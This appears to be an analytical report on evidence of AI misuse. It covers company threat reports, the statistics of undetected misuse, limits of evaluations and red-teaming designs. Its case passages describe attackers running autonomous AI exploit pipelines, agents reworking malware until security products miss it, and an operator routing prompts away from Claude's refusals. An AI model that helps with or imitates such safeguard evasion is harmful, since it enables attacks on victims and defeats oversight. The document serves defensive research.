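The September report describes individual operations in more depth. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (covertly using Claude's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the number of cases in each area is not a reliable guide to which kinds of misuse are most common.

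In its cyber cases, Anthropic tries to assess uplift, which it describes as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, by looking at speed, scale and depth. One group of criminals, for example, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. This shows what attackers can now do, but Anthropic observed only the attack with AI, so its investigators have to judge how much harm the group would have caused without it. They could compare the group with its own earlier attacks, although it might also have gained better tools or new members since then. Speed and scale are still worth recording, because a trial that counts only completed attacks would miss them.

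Usage records sometimes show what happened after a user got help from the model. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Outside evidence can also support a case. Anthropic says that a Russian espionage group stole data from hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi systems, and that Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026. For most cases, though, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of conversations they cannot read.

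### Scientists with unclear intentions

The five biology cases are the hardest to interpret. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, countries and institutions.

| Research | How the user used Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Sought help with a grant application, and later got help editing research documents | Blocked the application |
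| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planned studies and analysed data over several weeks | Confined the user to weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Had Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | Built a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins | Redesigned them by computer and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

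Each project could help with medicine or public health. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could provide early warning of a pandemic strain, but could also help someone create one. Anthropic was worried mostly by the context. For instance, the first project was planned at a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in reports to a national research programme. Secrecy can have innocent explanations, such as protecting unpublished work or hiding the use of a service that isn't available in the country. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional restrictions, so those bans are not findings of biological misuse.

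Anthropic argues that clear malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, because more capable actors know how to make their requests look legitimate. Researchers may not even know what their work is for: the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic's argument is plausible but hard to disprove, since a request that looks innocent could be taken as evidence of either innocence or skill. Investigators need independent evidence, such as funding, facilities or attempts to hide a sample's destination, before they can treat an ordinary-looking project as a threat.

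Anthropic reports that it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful use. This makes the five published cases look less representative, even of this small group, from which some of them may have come.

The cases are more useful for deciding which threat actors researchers should test, such as virologists who already have a laboratory and want help planning experiments. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so they let most of the work on venoms and toxins through. Anthropic judged that the bird-flu researcher got limited, mostly clerical help from the older models. Nobody can tell from the conversations how much time that help saved, but researchers could measure this with an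 uplift trial in which trained virologists plan a harmless study.

### What Google and OpenAI can see

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google drew on break-in investigations by its security consultancy, Mandiant, on tracking of threat groups, and on the defences on its own platforms. Investigators of a break-in can see what the attacker did to the victim, which a chat log seldom shows.

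The main finding came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. Help Net Security reports that it held software that compared popular web applications before and after security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on systems that had not yet been updated, all without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the attacker was doing more than experimenting. The software was connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally, so no AI company would have had a complete record of its use.

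Ten weeks earlier, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The change between the two reports shows only when Google discovered the system, since someone more careful could have built a similar one months before without leaving the server open. Google now expects sophisticated attacks that are autonomous from start to finish within three to six months, but it sells security services, and its own evidence so far covers only part of an attack.

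OpenAI's most comparable report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), came out earlier, in February. It is mainly about scams and covert influence operations, whereas the coverage of Google's report is about cyberattacks. The companies have different users and sources of evidence, and their investigators choose what to look for and publish, so this difference does not show that fraudsters prefer ChatGPT and hackers prefer Gemini.

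The two companies do agree that attackers mix tools. When OpenAI announced its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), it said that threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from the previous October, describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but would have needed help from others to find the videos and learn whether anyone watched them.

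### What remains out of view

A single well-documented case of someone misusing a model for a particular purpose is strong evidence that the threat exists, and it refutes any claim that nobody would attempt it. Estimating how common the misuse is would require a random sample of all conversations, including those that no classifier flagged. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A company would need to sample about 300,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one malicious conversation, which reviewers would then have to recognise.

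Some conversations cannot be sampled because AI companies offer certain business customers "zero data retention", under which the companies do not keep the conversations. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform serving the researchers used such an arrangement to hide what they were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners whose conversations Anthropic did not retain.

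People can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no provider can observe their use. In one of the weapons cases, a Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a model run on a private network. Anthropic could describe Claude's part of the project in detail, but could see the other model's work only where it came up in Claude's conversations.

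This makes a fall in recorded misuse difficult to interpret. The operator of the virology platform had built a system that sent prompts to more permissive models when Claude was likely to refuse them, and had tested it to make sure those prompts never reached Claude. Anthropic's records would therefore contain fewer dangerous requests, even if the researchers were making as many as before.

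## Why evaluations cannot list every future misuse

Trials test routes that researchers choose in advance, and company records contain only the misuse that someone noticed. Together they give a longer list of threats than either would alone, but four separate problems keep the list incomplete:

- There are more combinations of attacker, method and target than anyone can test.
- Rare events may not happen during a test, even a large one.
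- Models, tools and defences change after the test.
- Attackers can choose a route that nobody tested.

More testing helps with combinations and rare events, but it helps less with change, because nobody can test a tool that doesn't exist yet and attackers can look for any remaining gaps.

### More combinations than tests

If researchers describe threat actors by six attributes, such as skill, money and time, and each attribute has four levels, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible actor profiles. Zhang's taxonomy has five tiers for five of its attributes and four for the other, which gives 12,500. Combining the 4,096 profiles with 20 misuse pathways and three kinds of model access gives 245,760 threat models. A trial that can detect a rise in success from 5% to 15% needs about 276 people, so testing each of the 4,096 profiles on one pathway would take more than 1.1 million participants.

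The count exaggerates the difficulty, because many profiles are implausible (few organisations of 100 people have less than $1,000) and neighbouring profiles often give similar results. Researchers can also choose a set of 64 profiles that includes every combination of levels for any three of the six attributes. But 64 profiles can include at most a quarter of the 256 combinations for any four attributes. If a model were dangerous only when used by someone with expert knowledge, a laboratory, skill with AI and several free months, a set of that size would probably miss the danger.

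Coverage also depends on how finely researchers describe each case. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable sensors. One of their datasets had 1,533 short recordings of 14 activities, such as walking. When they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor, the 14 activities became 44 situations, and adding the intensity of the movement made 78. With still finer descriptions, about 95% of activity fell into situations with fewer than five recorded examples. Similarly, a trial with 150 novices may seem thorough but include very few people who have a chemistry background, a year to spare and a friend willing to help with programming.

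### Events too rare to appear

Suppose that researchers run 300 independent trials and see no harmful event. The true rate could still be above zero. If each trial has a chance p of producing an event, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because the bound for any large number of event-free trials is about 3 divided by that number. If the true rate were 1%, about one in 20 sets of 300 trials would still contain no event. So the result is compatible with up to 10,000 events in a million uses, if those uses resemble the trials. Lowering the bound to one event in a million would take about 3 million event-free trials.

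If all 300 trials involved people trying to do harm, the 1% applies only to malicious attempts, not to everything people do with the model. If 1 in 100,000 uses of a service is malicious, a million uses would include about 10 attempts, and a 1% success rate would produce 0.1 successful attempts on average. That might be tolerable for a small fraud but not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

The trials also have to be independent. In the earlier example, 300 answers from 10 people were equivalent to only about 44 independent ones. If the event occurred in none of 44 independent trials, the upper bound would be roughly 3 ÷ 44, or about 7%.

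### Estimating what a sample missed

When a company has recorded some misuse, analysts can use the cases they have to estimate how much they are missing. Imagine that a company has sorted 200 cases into 40 categories, and that 12 of the categories appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will belong to a new category. It is the number of categories seen once divided by the number of cases:

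12 ÷ 200 = 6%.

This works because one of the 200 cases, chosen at random, can stand in for the next case. Its category will be missing from the other 199 only if that category appeared once. That is true of 12 of the 200 cases, so the chance is 6%.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the error. If six of the categories appeared exactly twice, the typical error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so a true figure of 4% or 8% would be unsurprising. The estimate also does not show how many categories are missing. The 6% could be a few fairly common kinds of misuse or hundreds of rare ones.

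Anne Chao, a statistician, devised a lower bound for the total number of categories, including those nobody has seen. It adds a correction to the number seen, based on how many appeared once and how many twice:

40 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 52.

At least 12 categories are therefore probably missing. A category that appears only once was nearly missed, so if many more categories appear once than twice, the sample has probably missed many others. The same problem arises outside security, and *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) gives the examples of missing species and the words Shakespeare never used.

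The true total could be far above 52. If there were another 1,000 kinds of misuse, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the next case, together they would make up only 0.1% of cases, and a sample of 200 would have an 82% chance of containing none of them. Chao's bound would usually be the same with or without them. The bound also depends a good deal on how many categories appeared twice. It would be 58 if four had and 48 if nine had.

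Neither method can identify the missing categories or estimate how harmful they are. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by its consequences. This makes sense for known situations, but nobody can weight a kind of misuse they haven't thought of.

### The assumptions behind these estimates

Both estimates require independent draws from a stable population, sorted into fixed categories. Recorded misuse violates all three conditions.

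Cases are not independent, because one gang may hold many accounts and investigators follow leads from one account to the next. If 100 of the 200 cases came from a single gang, all in a category that other attackers also used, counting the gang once would leave 101 cases and double the Good-Turing estimate to 12 ÷ 101, or about 12%. If a company publishes its most novel cases, the estimate will instead be too high, because those cases will include many one-off categories.

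The population isn't stable either. The 6% applies only to the next case from the same population as the first 200. A new model may make a new kind of attack possible next month, and last year's one-off cases contain no information about it. Bans change the population too, since the attackers who remain are likely to be the hardest to catch.

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how analysts categorise cases, so it can change even when the attackers' behaviour does not. If analysts merged the 12 one-off categories into six pairs, no category would have appeared only once, and the estimate would drop from 6% to zero. If they described every case in enough detail to make it unique, the estimate would be 100%.

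Companies also cannot detect some misuse at all, such as anything people do with a model on their own computers. This misuse cannot enter the sample, so neither method can account for it. The estimates are most useful as a warning that a list is incomplete, and a low estimate on its own deserves little trust. A company could also track whether new kinds of misuse were becoming more common by keeping its categories the same and drawing a random sample of its users' conversations each month.

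### New areas in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and the range of subjects grew. It is hard to tell how much of that growth reflects new misuse and how much reflects new ways of finding and describing it.

| Report | Main cases or areas |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | An influence operation, misuse of leaked security-camera passwords, recruitment fraud, a novice attacker |
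| August 2025 | Cybercrime and fraud, including malicious software and false identities |
| November 2025 | Autonomous cyberattacks in a suspected state-sponsored campaign |
| September 2026 | Cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, distillation |

Anthropic's selection criteria seem to have changed, which may partly explain why surveillance, biology, conventional weapons and distillation look like new areas of misuse. The March report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), came out on 23 April and covered only a few cases, including a campaign that The Hacker News (2025) describes as targeting job seekers in Eastern Europe. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), Anthropic called these cases "representative of broader patterns". In September 2026, it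 described its cases as untypical and chose them for being notable and novel. Selecting for novelty tends to turn up more areas, as does covering about nine months of activity instead of a single campaign.

Classification also accounts for some of the change. In March 2025, Anthropic banned someone who was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras. In September 2026, it described a Russian espionage group that gained access to victims' live camera streams, and classified the case under cyber operations although the report had a separate area for surveillance. An analyst could reasonably have put either case under surveillance, and doing so with the first would have added that area to the first report. Whether a report includes distillation depends even more on definitions, since a report on harm to the public could leave out covert copying by a rival developer.

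Detection improved as well. Anthropic (2025) said in its August 2025 report that criminals were using AI at every stage of fraud, and on the report's web page it said that it had added new ways to detect malware after finding someone who apparently depended on Claude to write it (Anthropic, 2025). Later reports would therefore contain more malware cases even if attackers had changed nothing. The biology cases appeared in a report for which the company had also searched a month of activity linked to particular state institutions. Scientists at those institutions could have been doing similar work a year earlier without anyone looking.

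The best evidence of new misuse shows attackers using new methods within an existing area of misuse. Anthropic says the autonomous attack method it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Better detection could explain some of the additional cases, but publicly available software now reproduces much of the method, which is a separate reason to expect it to spread.

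Anthropic could partly measure how detection affects what it reports by running its March 2025 detection methods on conversations from 2026. If the old methods missed most of the biology cases, the absence of such cases from the earlier reports would be little evidence that the misuse wasn't happening then. Running the new methods on old conversations would be a more direct test, but it would be possible only if the company had kept them. Neither test would account for cases that investigators found but decided not to publish.

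For now, the increase to seven areas mainly suggests that the earlier reports were an incomplete guide to what to test. It is only weak evidence that people have invented four new kinds of misuse.

### When models, tools and defences change

A test result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of the benchmark's examples of a common software flaw. After a project called Naptime gave the model better supporting software (a scaffold), it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The original 5% was far below what the model could do, and attackers can make similar improvements after a model's release.

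New models can also become too capable for existing tests to show the limits of what they can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored nearly 100% on one cybersecurity benchmark, and that the company could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress. Its staff had also seen signs of abilities that they had expected to appear later.

Testing for warning signs helps only if developers test often enough to catch a sign before the dangerous ability appears. If they test every six months and the sign appears two months before the ability, there is only a one-in-three chance that a test will fall within those two months. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single improvement could produce the sign and the ability together, leaving no gap between them.

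Evidence of danger can also become outdated, because defences change. When a company fixes a software flaw, attacks that depended on it stop working, and a supplier that starts checking its customers can stop a plan that would have worked last year. Overestimating a danger because the evidence is old is usually less serious than underestimating one, since it leads developers to keep an unnecessary precaution. But that precaution still uses money and attention that could have gone to newer threats.

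### Attackers choose where to look

People who try to misuse AI models can respond to what they learn by switching to methods that an evaluation doesn't test, which makes a high percentage of coverage misleading.

Suppose there are 100 routes to misusing a model, and the developer has tested and blocked 95 of them. The other five still work. If each attacker picked a route at random and tried once, only 5% would succeed. But an attacker who kept trying new routes in random order would need about 17 attempts on average to find one of the five, and could then reuse that route or tell others about it. Blocking 95% of the routes would therefore delay persistent attackers but do little to reduce their eventual success.

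The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report automated a version of this search. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious software. If any did, the agents changed the software and tried again until none of them did.

Zhang summarises the usual view in cybersecurity that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders have to guard against everything. This holds when attackers can choose among many complete routes. Within a single route, the defender often has the advantage, because the attacker has to complete every necessary step and the defender may need to block only one. If all routes to a weapon require the same scarce material, controlling that material protects even against routes that nobody has listed.

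The time and money each attempt takes also matter. Seventeen attempts at breaking into a network may take an afternoon, but someone with one laboratory and little money could spend years on 17 biological projects. Untested routes therefore pose the greatest threat where a failed attempt takes little time and money and attackers quickly learn why it failed. Many attackers will keep using familiar methods as long as they work, so testing known routes remains worthwhile.

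### Whether tests can show safety

Some critics conclude from these problems that tests can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, said this to Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 February 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). He added that no amount of investment was likely to change this in the foreseeable future. The claim rests on a sound logical point. One successful attack proves that a harmful use exists, but however many attacks fail, someone else might still succeed.

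Krueger was speaking about superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people that could act on their own. Zhang applies the quotation to tests for misuse, where the argument is weaker. Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. But a human attacker can use only the abilities that humans can draw out of the model, while an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator found. So if evaluators were consistently better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their finding none would be real evidence about misuse.

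Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations almost certainly fall short of this standard. Evaluators have an advantage over attackers when they work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, but they lose most of that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not how much the model would help people who already have other tools. To find out how much danger the model adds, evaluators have to compare what people can do with and without it.

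Much of the disagreement comes from what people mean by "safe". At the same hearing, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for something like clinical trials before companies release chatbots for children, to check that the benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted companies to prove that their products would not make biological weapons for terrorists, and said that nobody currently knew how to guarantee this. A trial can help compare benefits and harms, but it cannot provide a guarantee, even for medicines. Patients also aren't usually looking for ways to harm other people with the medicine, as some users of AI models are.

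### What a trial can bound

A large enough trial can rule out a large average effect for stated people, tasks and models. Consider a trial with 1,000 people in each group, in which 50 people in each succeed. The observed difference is zero, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about 2 points. That is positive evidence of limited risk, and someone who says that tests cannot show safety would be wrong to dismiss it.

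But the bound applies only to the average gain. If the model turned 1% of participants from certain failures into certain successes and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 1 percentage point, well within the margin of error. A developer worried about rare, talented users would need to study them separately, and may not know how to recognise them in advance.

An evaluation's result applies only to the tested version of the model and the task that participants attempted. Most trials cover only part of a pathway to misuse, so a small gain at one step does not rule out a large one at another. Better supporting software could also change the result for the same model, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo.

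Even within those limits, the bound applies to a rate, not to the amount of harm. A developer has to find out from other sources how many people will try and how much damage each success would do.

A developer could therefore defend the claim that a particular model gives biology undergraduates little help with certain tasks over eight weeks. To claim that nobody can seriously misuse the model, the developer would need further arguments about other people, routes and tools, which no trial result can replace.

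### Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6

Anthropic ran into this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time set thresholds of dangerous ability, and CBRN-4 was the next one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the system card, Anthropic judged, with what it called a substantial degree of uncertainty, that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Zhang's account is somewhat starker than the card's summary, in which Anthropic did rule the threshold out.

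Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a set of biology tests. But in a trial with experts, it helped participants slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it still made critical errors that would have caused their plans to fail. The company gave weight to the trial, which is reasonable because it involved people using the model, which is closer to the threat. But the slightly lower result could be due to chance or to differences between the participants.

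A larger trial with more biologists would have given a more precise estimate of how much the model helps biologists, but it would not have shown what a state weapons programme is missing. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors, the abilities they would need, and how those abilities translate into real risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

Anthropic designed some of its tests so that a poor result would rule out a dangerous ability. A high score on such a test removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the outside commentator thezvi argued that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing level of protection, but that its process for making these decisions was breaking down and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

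The system card describes two different responses to unclear results. For weapons, Anthropic relied on its judgement that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and said it would continue to invest in threat models, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but it still prepared the risk report that crossing this threshold would have required, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement.

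## Using red-teaming to find misuse nobody specified

Red-teaming can find harmful uses that trials and company records both miss, if the red-teamers can choose what to try. But companies also use the word for checking whether a model will help with one named crime. This tests a known threat, and it needs a different design from a search for unknown ones.

### Searching instead of testing

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can hold a phone conversation. It could test a known threat by asking 200 people to make the model pose as a bank's fraud department and counting how many succeed. To search for unknown threats, it would ask people how they could use the model to hurt someone, and let them choose the crime.

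A company testing for a threat it has already defined wants participants who resemble that threat actor. When it is searching for misuse nobody has specified, it wants participants who differ from each other, since a former debt collector, a nurse and a locksmith would probably think of different crimes. These participants also need the freedom to drop a plan and follow up an odd reply, though that freedom would ruin a comparison between groups.

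Reporting a success rate requires counting failures, but red-teamers searching for misuse tend to write up only what worked. When an area has no findings, the company then can't tell whether red-teamers tried 500 times and failed or never tried at all. Logging failed attempts solves this problem with little effort.

A red-teaming search has no natural end, unlike a test, which ends when the planned number of people have finished. Organisers often stop when the money runs out or when new findings become rare.

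### Four ways to search

| Design | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open exploration by varied participants | Harms for which the organisers had no category | Misuse that takes expertise or long effort |
| Domain experts following a threat model | Technically demanding misuse | Threats outside their field or the threat model |
| Assigned combinations of harm and targeted group | Failures that appear only in certain combinations | Harms and groups that are not on the list |
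| Automated search rewarded for variety | Many different prompts for known harms | Harms outside its fixed categories |

In an early exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 American crowdworkers to make a chatbot behave badly and largely let them choose the topics. The researchers published the 38,961 attempts, including the failures. Some were surprising, such as subtle requests for misinformation and a small cluster about animal abuse. When reviewers later labelled a sample using 20 topics, they often chose "Other", so the crowdworkers had found harms that the list did not cover.

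People searched less widely than the number of attempts suggests. About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Most were paid per set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a different group to insult. The researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic staff, experimenting informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the data.

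Some crowdworkers asked about weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. Domain experts can judge such answers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and found that experts explored their chosen risks in more detail, while crowds with little time kept returning to areas where it was easy to succeed.

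A threat model gives experts somewhere to start. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. This keeps the team focused on serious outcomes, but the team has to think of those outcomes first.

Organisers can also assign each person something specific to attack. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. A program wrote the instructions by randomly combining up to five elements, such as which rule to make the model break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the race and gender of the group to target. The model was more likely to produce such content about some combinations of race and gender than its results for each alone would predict. An open search might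 not have produced enough examples of each combination to show this.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those from a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, the Anthropic exercise, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 clusters. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and image analysis, contained 44% of the flagged real conversations but at most 1.3% of those from any red-teaming exercise. Many of the flagged conversations were probably ordinary failures rather than misuse, and unlike real users, participants in the 2024 study could not upload files. Even so, all three exercises barely covered these two areas, although their instructions were very different.

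Automated search replaces the participants with a program. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the program tries to fill every square of a grid with an effective prompt by adapting prompts from other squares. The grid might have kinds of harm along one side and styles of request along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which presents the same method, argues for rewarding variety because developers need varied examples to train a model that withstands many kinds of attack.

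The program's designers fix the categories in advance. If they chose 10 harms and 10 styles, the program could fill all 100 squares and still miss the most dangerous use because it belonged to an eleventh kind of harm. *Rainbow Teaming* lists this limitation and two others: the method needs a lot of computing power and is a poor way to look for one specific behaviour.

A company that can run several red-teaming designs should probably begin with open exploration, because it is the most likely to reveal new categories of misuse. The company can then use assigned combinations and automated search to learn how far each new problem extends, and ask experts to examine the problems that require specialist knowledge.

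### Who finds a harm and who recognises it

Organisers often recruit varied participants, hoping they will attack in different ways. Weidinger and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea by having members of a demographic group make about half of the attacks aimed at that group. These members were not significantly more successful than outsiders.

Group membership made more difference to people who judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (The paper's combined figure for outsiders is 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but neither fits with 41% on each rule.) So a company that recruits a varied team to attack a model but a uniform team to judge the results may miss some of what the attackers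 find.

These results concern offensive content, where personal experience is a form of expertise. For fraud or cyberattacks, differences in occupation may matter more than differences in race or gender.

Judges often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.32 when people rated success on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. If judges called 35% of attacks successful, a score of 0.49 would mean that two judges disagreed on about 23% of attacks.

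Weidinger and colleagues took more care, using medical professionals and fact-checkers for some topics and asking judges to explain their ratings. The judges' agreement on yes-or-no ratings was still only 0.47, though on a slightly different statistic. Both scores are far below the 0.70 that the 2026 guidelines for AI trials recommend. Ganguli and colleagues listed what counts as a successful attempt among the field's open questions, and it is still the title question of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).

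Disagreement between judges makes an attack success rate less reliable, but it is less of a problem when the aim is to find new kinds of misuse. If one judge in three sees a serious problem, the organisers can investigate it without settling whether the attack "succeeded". Weidinger and colleagues sent strong disagreements to another judge, who read both explanations. Some disputes were about the rules themselves, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks them.

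Practitioners also disagree about how much of the search to automate. Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say this volume made fully manual testing impractical. They say automation helped the team find problems faster and cover more risks, but still call the human element crucial. Researchers at RAND argued in 2024 that real attacks are too creative for anyone to automate red-teaming adequately.

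Both views draw on experience and argument, not on a direct comparison. Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare people with automated methods in 2022, and Weidinger and colleagues were still recommending such comparisons two years later. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same budget and model. It would also count different kinds of misuse instead of successful prompts, because a program can easily produce a thousand successful prompts that all show the same kind.

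### RAND's planning teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND experiment that combined red-teaming with a randomised trial. Anthropic later contrasted its own planning trials with this experiment. In the main comparison, 12 teams of three played attackers in one of four scenarios, with actors ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Eight teams had the internet and one of two chatbots, and four had only the internet. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan however it liked.

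Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biology and for operations. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a high score in one area would do less to offset a low score in the other. A plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

Plans made with a chatbot scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. Chance could easily produce this difference of −0.22 (P = 0.64). The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8, so the chatbots could have improved plans by about 0.8 points.

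Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could detect a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. The tenfold estimate is probably too low, because the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change being detected. The usual calculation gives (1.0 ÷ 0.22)² ≈ 21 times as many teams.

The result also applies only to two chatbots from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards on. One of them refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The experiment did not include models retrained to help plan an attack, and nobody carried out a plan. Mouton and colleagues accept that their results could not rule out a risk, but they also conclude that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots' abilities. The chat logs give that conclusion some support, but the comparison between teams is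 too imprecise to establish it. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also warned against treating the findings as conclusive.

Three extra teams showed how much the results depended on the people involved. In one scenario, where three teams used the same chatbot, the team with little experience of biology or chatbots scored 1.25, the standard team scored 3.24, and a team of chatbot specialists scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 plans. The specialists' score may be somewhat generous because their plan skipped the group discussion that lowered other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the plan's quality mainly to careful reading of published research, with little help from the chatbot. That finding is useful for mapping threats, although the trial was not designed to measure it.

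Giving teams the freedom to make such discoveries also makes the trial less precise. Teams chose goals of different difficulty, and one spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. Mouton and colleagues suggest giving future teams more shared information and guidance, which would make the chatbot's effect easier to see. But they warn that too much standardisation leads to defences against only a few expected threats. Researchers could avoid this conflict by letting teams search freely first, then running a separate trial on the most worrying routes they find.

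### When new findings become rare

When one group of red-teamers has almost stopped finding new kinds of misuse, people from another profession may still find more. Suppose a company runs five rounds of red-teaming with the same group of software engineers. They find 20 new kinds of misuse in the first round, then 11, 6, 3 and 1, for a total of 41. Each round yields roughly half as many as the one before, so the organisers expect about one more from all future rounds combined and conclude that they have found nearly everything. A group of accountants then finds nine more in a single round.

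A simple model explains how the engineers' results could look so complete. Suppose there are 42 kinds of misuse that they are able to think of, and that each one they have not yet found has a 50% chance of coming up in any round. The expected number of new findings in round *r* is

42 × (1/2)^*r*,

which gives about 21, 10.5, 5.3, 2.6 and 1.3. This is very close to the observed sequence. Now suppose there are also nine kinds of misuse that would occur only to someone who knows how companies handle invoices. The engineers have no chance of finding them, so the expected numbers don't change at all. They would be the same if there were 900.

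The decline therefore reflected how much the engineers had left to contribute. It gave no information about threats they couldn't find, and neither would a Good-Turing estimate based on their findings. The organisers thought they had found 98% of the kinds of misuse (41 of about 42), but the true share was at most 82% (41 of 50).

The accountants' profession may not explain their success, since any new group might have found several more misuses by looking at the model afresh. The organisers could check this by also inviting engineers who hadn't tested the model before. If those engineers found eight misuses, then the accountants succeeded more because they were new to the model than because of their field.

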